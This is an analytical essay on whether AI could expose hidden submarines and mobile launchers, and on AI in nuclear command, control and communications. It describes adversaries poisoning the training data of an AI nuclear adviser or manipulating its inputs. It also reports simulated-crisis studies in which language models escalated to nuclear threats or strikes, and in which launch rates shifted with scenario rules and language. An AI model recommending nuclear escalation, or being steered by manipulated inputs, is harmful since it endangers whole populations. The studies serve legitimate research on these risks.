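A submarine's detected position also goes out of date. As with mobile launchers, the area to search grows with time. A submarine moving at 10 km/h could be anywhere in an area of about 310 square kilometres after one hour and 31,000 square kilometres after ten. An attacker therefore has to follow each submarine or keep finding it again.

Tracking software links successive contacts into the likely path of a submarine. False contacts can form many equally plausible paths. Stefanick notes that above a certain density of false alarms, a tracking system can fail even with unlimited computing power. The best reason to take a tenfold cut in false alarms seriously is that it could bring their density below this threshold and make a useless system work. The threshold depends on the sensors, the water and the targets.

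To follow a submarine by passive sonar, a vehicle has to be quieter than its target and preferably faster, since it must keep changing position to judge the distance. Underwater drones are usually slow and soon run out of energy, so they would have to work in relays. Stefanick estimates that if drones could signal to each other over 10 kilometres, covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 of them, with many more in transit or under repair. Even a 10-kilometre signal would probably be loud enough for the submarine to hear.

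### The case for transparent oceans

People who expect ocean transparency, a state in which navies can reliably find and follow submerged submarines over wide areas, usually picture huge numbers of sensors, with AI combining signals too faint to mean much separately. The naval analyst Sidharth Kaushal argues in RUSI's *Transparent Sea* (2024) that submarine hunters already have plenty of good sensors but lack a way to sort through more and messier data than people can manage, which is the kind of work AI does well.

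In the boldest forecast, David Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering writing for his university, City St George's, suggests that by the 2030s the oceans may be as transparent to sensors as the skies became to radar in the twentieth century. Ships, aircraft and drone boats would carry transmitters and receivers that together locate a submarine. Satellites would flag anomalies for local sensors to investigate, and seabed fibre-optic cables might also serve as a worldwide array of microphones.

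Much of this equipment would have peaceful uses. In *Fluid Foundations*, Mendenhall treats transparency as a matter of degree and points out that civilian needs such as climate research increasingly drive progress in ocean sensing. A navy searching for submarines could therefore benefit from instruments installed for other purposes.

China is already building a network of ocean sensors. Graham and Singer's *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* describes five layers, from the seabed to space, built under a strategy called Transparent Ocean. In August 2025, Chinese and Russian forces practised hunting submarines together near Vladivostok, sharing tracks and data about the water in real time. Graham and Singer expect China to extend the system across several seas and oceans.

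In the Australian National University study *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), Bradbury, Bainbridge, Daniell and colleagues asked whether science and technology would expose missile submarines by the 2050s, when the boats that navies are now building will still be in service. They concluded that the oceans would probably become transparent in most circumstances, and that hiding from the new sensors might be impossible.

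### Why most of the evidence favours the submarine

Eli Sanchez, a nuclear-security researcher at MIT, assessed each of these technologies in a seminar paper, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*. He concluded that quantum sensors and new acoustic sensors don't address the problems that limit detection, while lidar and satellites would need implausibly large advances. Only AI applied to passive sonar looked promising, and the published results suggested an incremental improvement. In the journal version, *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

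Stefanick argues that new technology is more likely to protect submarines than to expose them. A navy can put sensors in its own waters, connect them to the shore by cable and train its software on years of local recordings. It also knows where its own vessels were, so it can check the software's results. A distant attacker has none of these advantages. Stefanick also finds that neural networks still do worse as the signal weakens against the background noise, and the signal from a modern submarine is very weak.

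Cheap decoys can also deceive sonar. A decoy can play a recording of a real submarine through an underwater loudspeaker, and at long range shallow water removes the high frequencies that might reveal the fake. Russia's Surrogat drone can reportedly imitate a submarine over a range of 1,400 kilometres.

China's network fits Stefanick's argument better than Stupples's. It seriously threatens American submarines near China, but a system near a country's own shores is little evidence that anyone could cover the open Atlantic. A witness told the UK Parliament's Defence Committee in February 2026 that NASA had once made a small stretch of coastal water transparent by layering several sensors, and that nobody could do the same across a whole ocean.

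The Australian study is harder to dismiss because it deliberately considers broad areas of future science instead of particular devices. A forecast about the 2050s can be right even if every sensor now on offer fails. But it is still a forecast, whereas Stefanick and Sanchez cite specific physical limits. Their weakness is that they rely on unclassified research, and navies don't publish their best sonar results. An outsider in the 1970s would probably have underestimated how well the Americans could follow Soviet submarines.

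### Open oceans and protected waters

American missile submarines patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific, mostly without escorts. In an area ten times as large as the one in Stefanick's example, ten hunters would need almost two years for one sweep and about five years for a 95 per cent chance of finding a given submarine. These figures assume the hunters could hear an American submarine from 10 kilometres away, which is doubtful.

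Russian and Chinese submarines are probably noisier than American ones, and they have to pass American allies to reach the open ocean. They mostly stay in bastions, which are protected waters close to home, such as the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk for Russia and the South China Sea and Yellow Sea for China. Each country's bastions cover roughly 3 million square kilometres. Aircraft, surface ships, mines and seabed sensors defend the bastions, but the aircraft and ships are then unavailable for other work.

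The longer an American submarine searches a bastion, the more likely it is to run into one of the defender's sensors. If those sensors detect it at three times the rate at which it detects its target, the defender will make the first detection three times out of four. A missile submarine can also lead a follower past the sensors, even without knowing it is being followed, a practice that Cold War analysts called delousing. The hunters can also use decoys and jamming, and a 2023 Hudson Institute study urged the US Navy to do so.

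The number of submarines at sea matters as much as geography. RUSI's *Unstable, Uncertain, Unaware* observes that Britain often relies on a single submarine at sea. Having to find every submarine makes a whole arsenal very hard to locate, but this gives much less protection when an attacker has to find only one.

Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, recalled that when the Americans trailed Soviet missile submarines, "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". Many of the Soviet boats were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Americans could also wait near the ports and follow the submarines as they left, which avoided a long random search.

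The Americans didn't need a revolutionary sensor for this, but their method depended on being much quieter than the target. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain that advantage over Russia or China. The United States also had only 50 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 2022, down from 96 in 1985, and in a war over Taiwan its commanders would want them for many other jobs. James Fanell, a retired American naval intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that the navy had to follow every Chinese missile submarine from the start of its patrol, because it couldn't be confident of finding them once a crisis began.

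### A rapid lead in AI

All these judgements assume that technology improves slowly enough for the other side to respond. Pimpale argues that a large lead in AI could make that assumption false for submarines and launchers together. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware tenfold for the leading country. That country could then afford a dense constellation of radar satellites to look for launchers and submarine wakes, lidar satellites to look for submarines within 200 metres of the surface, and fleets of drones to follow whatever they found. A rival without such AI would pay far more for each new missile or submarine than the leader paid to counter it.

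The tenfold cost reduction would be hard to achieve. Pimpale bases the figure partly on the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend between about half and 70 per cent of their money on research and administration. If AI made all of that work free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing and components, and Pimpale argues that much of their cost comes from engineering and testing.

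Cheaper hardware would weaken some of the sceptics' arguments more than others. At a hypothetical price of $1 million each, Stefanick's 100,000 drones would cost $100 billion. At a tenth of that price they would cost $10 billion, which a superpower could afford. But the submarine could still hear the drones signalling, and adding cheap radar satellites would not help detect a wake that never reaches the surface. Physical limits on detection protect mobile launchers less than submarines, so a country with a large AI lead would probably be able to threaten launchers first. Even then, the attacker may not have the cost advantage, because the defender's netting and dummy vehicles are so cheap.

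Winter-Levy and Lalwani reply, in their interview with 80,000 Hours, that the outcome depends on whether AI improves faster than the threatened states can adapt. Even after an overnight breakthrough, armed forces would take a long time to test the new technology and change their plans. Leaders would still doubt that a strike would work, because nobody can rehearse it, and they might refuse to use even a real advantage. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it alone had nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy mentions Geist's argument that some search problems may be too hard for any computer, but isn't sure he would go that far. Lalwani accepts that a very fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months, "could really change the calculus".

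Geist and Lohn left superintelligence out of their 2018 analysis, but by November 2026 some forecasters expected it much sooner than they had before. These forecasts make it riskier to count on decades of warning. Superintelligence would not necessarily let a navy fill an ocean with drones within a year or two, because factories, launches and sea trials take time even when the design work takes little effort. Software that extracts more information from existing sonar recordings and satellite images could arrive much sooner.

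## AI in nuclear command and control

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) must allow a government to order a launch after a first strike, because submarines that survive the strike don't deter an attacker if they can't be ordered to fire. It must also guard against a launch in response to an attack that isn't happening. Measures that make one failure less likely often make the other more likely. AI could be used in almost any part of NC3, and the risks depend a great deal on which part.

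### From warning to launch

NC3 works roughly as a chain, and AI has some conceivable job at every link.

| Link | What happens | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Satellites and radars watch for missile launches | Pick faint signals out of noise |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether an attack is real | Compare sensors and flag likely false alarms |
| Advice | Aides brief the leader on the options | Predict the enemy's reactions, draft or rank options |
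| Decision | The leader chooses | Choose in the leader's place |
| Order | Staff authenticate and transmit the order | Route messages around damage, spot forgeries |
| Launch | Crews fire the weapons | Fire them without a crew |

Geist and Lohn thought it unlikely that a machine would decide and launch by itself, the scenario at the center of popular fears. Leaders are reluctant to give up the power to launch, and automatic retaliation doesn't help them manage a crisis or force a rival to back down. Software that processes warnings or gives advice is far more plausible. Governments already use simulations and data analysis in this way, and such software can influence a decision to launch without controlling any weapons. A rival could also use AI to break into NC3 systems.

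### RAND's trusted adviser

Geist and Lohn's main example is a decision support system that advises on escalation. Participants in their San Francisco workshop disagreed sharply about it. Some wanted to keep escalation decisions strictly human, while others called that unrealistic. The younger participants seemed more comfortable with such a system.

Commanders would probably come to trust AI gradually. Geist and Lohn suggest that by 2040 an AI system might play parts of a military wargame better than any human. Commanders who had watched it win would give its advice at least as much weight as a human adviser's. They would also have spent years letting software plan their journeys and answer their emails. But success at those tasks is poor evidence of competence in a nuclear crisis.

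No two countries have ever fought a nuclear war with each other, so an AI adviser would have to learn from simulations and exercises, which reflect the beliefs of whoever designed them. Geist and Lohn add, fairly, that human advisers have the same problem. But a president can consult several people who trained in different places and are likely to make different mistakes, while copies of one model will tend to make the same mistake.

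Nuclear war is also adversarial. A rival could gain far more by corrupting an AI nuclear adviser than by sabotaging a commuter's route to work. It could hack the system to alter the data going in, the advice coming out, or what appears on the screen. It could also poison the training data or manipulate the inputs of a finished system, as a missile force might do to hide its launchers. For a nuclear adviser, those inputs might be troop movements in a particular pattern or public statements in a particular order.

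The rival would find it difficult to manipulate the inputs because it wouldn't know everything the software took into account, but it might try anyway. Geist and Lohn imagine an attacker that believes it has found a pattern of launches that the defender's software will classify as safe while the missiles are in flight. Even if the attacker were wrong, this belief could lead it to start a nuclear war. Testers can look for such weaknesses in advance, but only for the ones they think of.

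The Complacents at RAND's workshops thought that judging nuclear escalation required such broad understanding that a computer able to do it better than people could also do nearly everything else better. That was a reason not to worry in 2018, but it is a much weaker reason now.

In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, an article for the Arms Control Association, Kimball (2026) worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgement. He also fears that an algorithm will give commanders under pressure a menu of options that leaves out the more creative ones. Leaders may never notice that a good option is missing, which makes this failure harder to correct than a bad option they can see and reject.

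### Early warning and the false alarm of 1983

AI could also make nuclear war less likely. Geist and Lohn argue that it could make early-warning systems more reliable and so reduce the danger of launch under attack. In time, even an imperfect system might make fewer errors than the people it assisted.

The false alarm of September 1983 is the natural test case for AI in nuclear command and control. A new Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm.

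Petrov's job was to assess warnings, and he had no authority to launch anything. The crucial human judgement that night therefore came two steps before the leader's decision. Petrov could draw on another sensor and a general idea of what an American attack would look like, both independent of the satellite software. Modern AI might well have recognised the reflections if its developers had thought to include such cases in its training.

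A little probability shows how much better software could help. Let *p* be the chance of a real attack on a given day, *d* the chance that the system detects one, and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a day without one. Then:

P(attack | alarm) = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose the system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and that AI then cuts false alarms to one day in 10,000. These numbers are invented.

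| Situation | Chance an alarm is real, original system | After a tenfold cut in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Calm day (*p* = 1 in a million) | about 0.1% | about 1% |
| Severe crisis (*p* = 1 in 100) | about 91% | about 99% |

With either system, an officer should disbelieve the alarm on a calm day, and a leader would find it very hard to ignore in a severe crisis. How believable the alarm is depends mostly on *p*, which satellites cannot measure. Officers and leaders have to estimate *p* from politics, and an AI system that did so for them would be acting as an adviser again, with no real data to learn from.

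Fewer false alarms make disaster less likely, unless officers become much more willing to believe the ones that remain. Suppose a system produces ten false alarms over some period and officers would act on 5 per cent of them, or 0.5 on average. If AI cuts the ten to one but officers trust the new system enough to act on 60 per cent of its false alarms, the average rises to 0.6. For that to happen, officers must become twelve times as likely to act on a false alarm, so better warning would probably still reduce the risk under ordinary automation bias, but not if officers simply passed on whatever the software reported.

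Geist and Lohn also suggest that better intelligence could make a surprise attack harder to prepare and allies easier to reassure. That might allow the United States to keep a smaller arsenal, which would alarm its rivals less. But these benefits would require all sides to have similar intelligence, peaceful intentions and well-founded confidence in their systems, in which case they might not need the AI. An aggressor that felt sure it could predict a rival's reactions might also take more risks.

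Geist and Lohn's boldest suggestion is to give the rival a copy of the software that advises on escalation. The rival could then see which actions would bring a nuclear response, which would make miscalculation much less likely. But the rival could also go right up to that threshold, or search the software for weaknesses. Geist and Lohn reply that designers should assume the enemy will obtain the algorithm anyway, and should build it to remain secure if that happens.

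### Perimetr and the human in the loop

Late in the Cold War, Soviet leaders feared an American strike that would kill them before they could respond. According to Geist and Lohn, the Soviets reportedly considered a system nicknamed "Dead Hand", which would launch the surviving missiles automatically if it couldn't contact the political leadership. They seem to have chosen a less drastic version called Perimetr, which would automatically give field commanders the authority to launch but leave the decision to a human. Russian media accounts say that Perimetr still exists and uses some kind of AI, though the term is too broad to show what the system does.

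A reasonable argument for such a system is that a leader who knows retaliation will follow even if he dies has less reason to fire on an ambiguous warning. Survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, cited in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), also suggest that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control.

But Perimetr transfers authority when the people receiving it know least. Petrov could check the warning against radar and call his superiors. A field commander using Perimetr might know only that Moscow had stopped communicating and that the system had passed him the decision. Both cases have a human in the loop, but the commander might have no way to find out that the machine was wrong.

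A president deciding whether to launch under attack could be closer to the second position. He would have minutes to decide, and most of what he knew would come from a briefing that software had helped to filter. In practice, whoever set the alarm threshold and chose the options on the list would make much of the decision. AI could give him more time by speeding up the assessment, though Kimball expects AI-enabled warfare to leave less time for human judgement overall.

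A rule that a person must act before any launch prevents a single software fault from starting a war, and people do sometimes refuse to launch. How much more the rule protects against war depends on whether the person has time to think, has information the software hasn't already processed, and can reject the software's output without ruining their career.

### Language models in simulated crises

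Researchers have recently begun putting language models in simulated crises to test how an AI adviser might behave. In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models run fictional countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Developers have since replaced those models.

Payne, who works at King's College London, ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, totaling 329 turns. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, leading a nuclear power loosely based on the early Cold War. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intended action and then privately chose an action that could differ from the one announced. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

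| Model | Reached the nuclear-use threshold or higher | Reached a strategic nuclear threat or higher | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats and strikes. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing.

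GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently depending on the type of scenario. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight with a deadline, escalating much further as time ran out. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

The figures look worse than they are, partly because Payne's "tactical use" column counts every action at or above a certain rung of the escalation ladder, and some of the higher rungs are only threats. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war. Both times it reached that level, it had chosen a lower rung and a rule simulating accidents raised its choice to the top. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war, by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. Each model's percentages are based on only 14 appearances, counting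 both sides of its game against itself, so a single appearance moves them by seven points.

The scoring is a bigger problem. The side that escalated further on a turn generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game, so a model that kept escalating may simply have been playing well.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models with an even stronger incentive to launch. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country on one move against an opponent that couldn't retaliate, and launching guaranteed victory. Touchent presented the scenarios as a board game, partly because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use. GPT-5.2 launched in 93 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the scenario and language. Claude Sonnet 4.6, when it was already winning, launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. In a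 further test that kept the prompt in English, it launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much more restraint. They gave eight models 151 multiple-choice scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers, but chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. The models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use about 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States.

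All three of these 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2. It almost always launched in Touchent's, never deliberately chose all-out war in Payne's, and almost never used nuclear weapons in Jensen's. The rules of the test evidently matter at least as much as the model, so these percentages don't estimate how often a real system would recommend a nuclear strike. A military would give its system different instructions, data and tools, and its officers could question or ignore the answer. A game also can't measure how often real crises arise.

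The models' inconsistency is more worrying. In Jensen's crisis scenarios, all five answers to a question agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and for 24 per cent of questions a model chose a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. A leader who asked only once would not see this variation. Human advisers also disagree, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. Consistency isn't the same as safety either, since the most consistent model in the crisis scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also chose nuclear use most often.

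### Attacking a rival's command system

An attacker could use AI against an enemy's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) rather than to improve its own judgement. AI can help find software flaws and produce convincing false messages or data. An attack might blind the enemy's warning sensors or stop a launch order from reaching its missiles. If the attacker could stop the order, it would not need to find the enemy's hidden submarines.

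Nuclear states protect themselves by keeping several separate communication links that can carry the same order. An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of cutting each of five independent links has only about a 59 per cent chance of cutting all five. But if a government installs the same AI software in several links, one flaw could disable them all at once.

As with a strike on the weapons themselves, the attacker can't rehearse, because a live test might reveal the intrusion and let the defender repair the flaw. Even after a successful break-in, the attacker can't be sure it has found every backup system.

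Britain has a further safeguard that involves no electronics at all. A new prime minister writes a "letter of last resort" for the commander of each missile submarine, who opens it if an attack appears to have destroyed the government. The letter might order retaliation, forbid it or leave the choice to the commander. An attacker who cuts every link to London therefore still has to fear a nuclear response. The arrangement does rely on a crew working out from under the sea whether their country still exists. (One of the checks is reportedly whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air.)

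AI-assisted hacking therefore looks like a poor basis for a disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear state, but it could more easily cause a war by accident. A government that finds an intruder in its warning network during a crisis can't easily tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing an attack. Cheaper hacking will probably mean more intruders. Physical attacks on command systems carry the same danger. Kimball warns that AI-guided weapons could strike nuclear-related infrastructure and provoke retaliation, and says India launched such an attack in its 2025 war with Pakistan, which did not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

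### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. The promises differ in how much of the nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) chain they cover.

On 16 November 2024 the United States and China affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Read literally, this rules out letting a machine decide to launch, but allows AI to detect an attack, assess it and write the president's options. It is also a political statement with no definitions or means of verification.

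The French and British promise is broader, covering "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", which should include assessment and advice. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review used almost the same language about decisions by the American president. But an officer could approve whatever the software produced and still satisfy a promise of human involvement in "informing" a decision.

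American law concentrates on the later steps of nuclear command, when orders are checked and carried out. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the U.S. Congress's annual defence act, states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks on orders and the principle that humans must act to carry out the president's decision. It also supports using AI to strengthen early-warning networks and make planning more efficient. It sets no technical standard for AI systems.

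The widest demand, for human control and oversight of the whole NC3 system, comes from the UN General Assembly's resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution also urged nuclear states to publish policies explaining how they would ensure this. The United Nations reported a vote of 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained.

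Oddly, these governments voted against something very close to their own stated policy. They may have objected to the wider scope, or to other countries making demands about their nuclear forces. The United States also opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general, though it had supported a similar one in 2024. It said the measure risked leading to centralised global control of the technology (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

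Kimball wanted Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to use their September 2026 summit in Washington to start talks on nuclear risks and on rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems. At the summit, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two leaders also agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

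Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the agreement. One requires humans to be involved in "any military decisions", while in the other both sides agree that "no major military operation" should start without a human. These are very different commitments, and neither mentions nuclear weapons.

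Voice of America reported that month that the military agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). But this is a general principle, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The 2024 sentence therefore remains more useful for nuclear weapons than anything Bessent described.

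Kimball argues that keeping a human in the loop is necessary but not enough. Governments have not agreed on what the phrase means and have no way to hold one another to it. He wants a formal commitment, ideally binding, as well as regular reports on AI in nuclear operations, independent audits, and automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. Audits would be the hardest to obtain, because states would have to reveal how some of their most secret systems work. A firebreak would also need to distinguish a dangerous action from a legitimate order, which is difficult for software alone.

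He also wants nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. This would help the person in the loop more than a better definition would, since even perfect software is no use to a leader who has no time to question it. But a government will find it hard to give up launch under attack while it fears its missiles and submarines might not survive.
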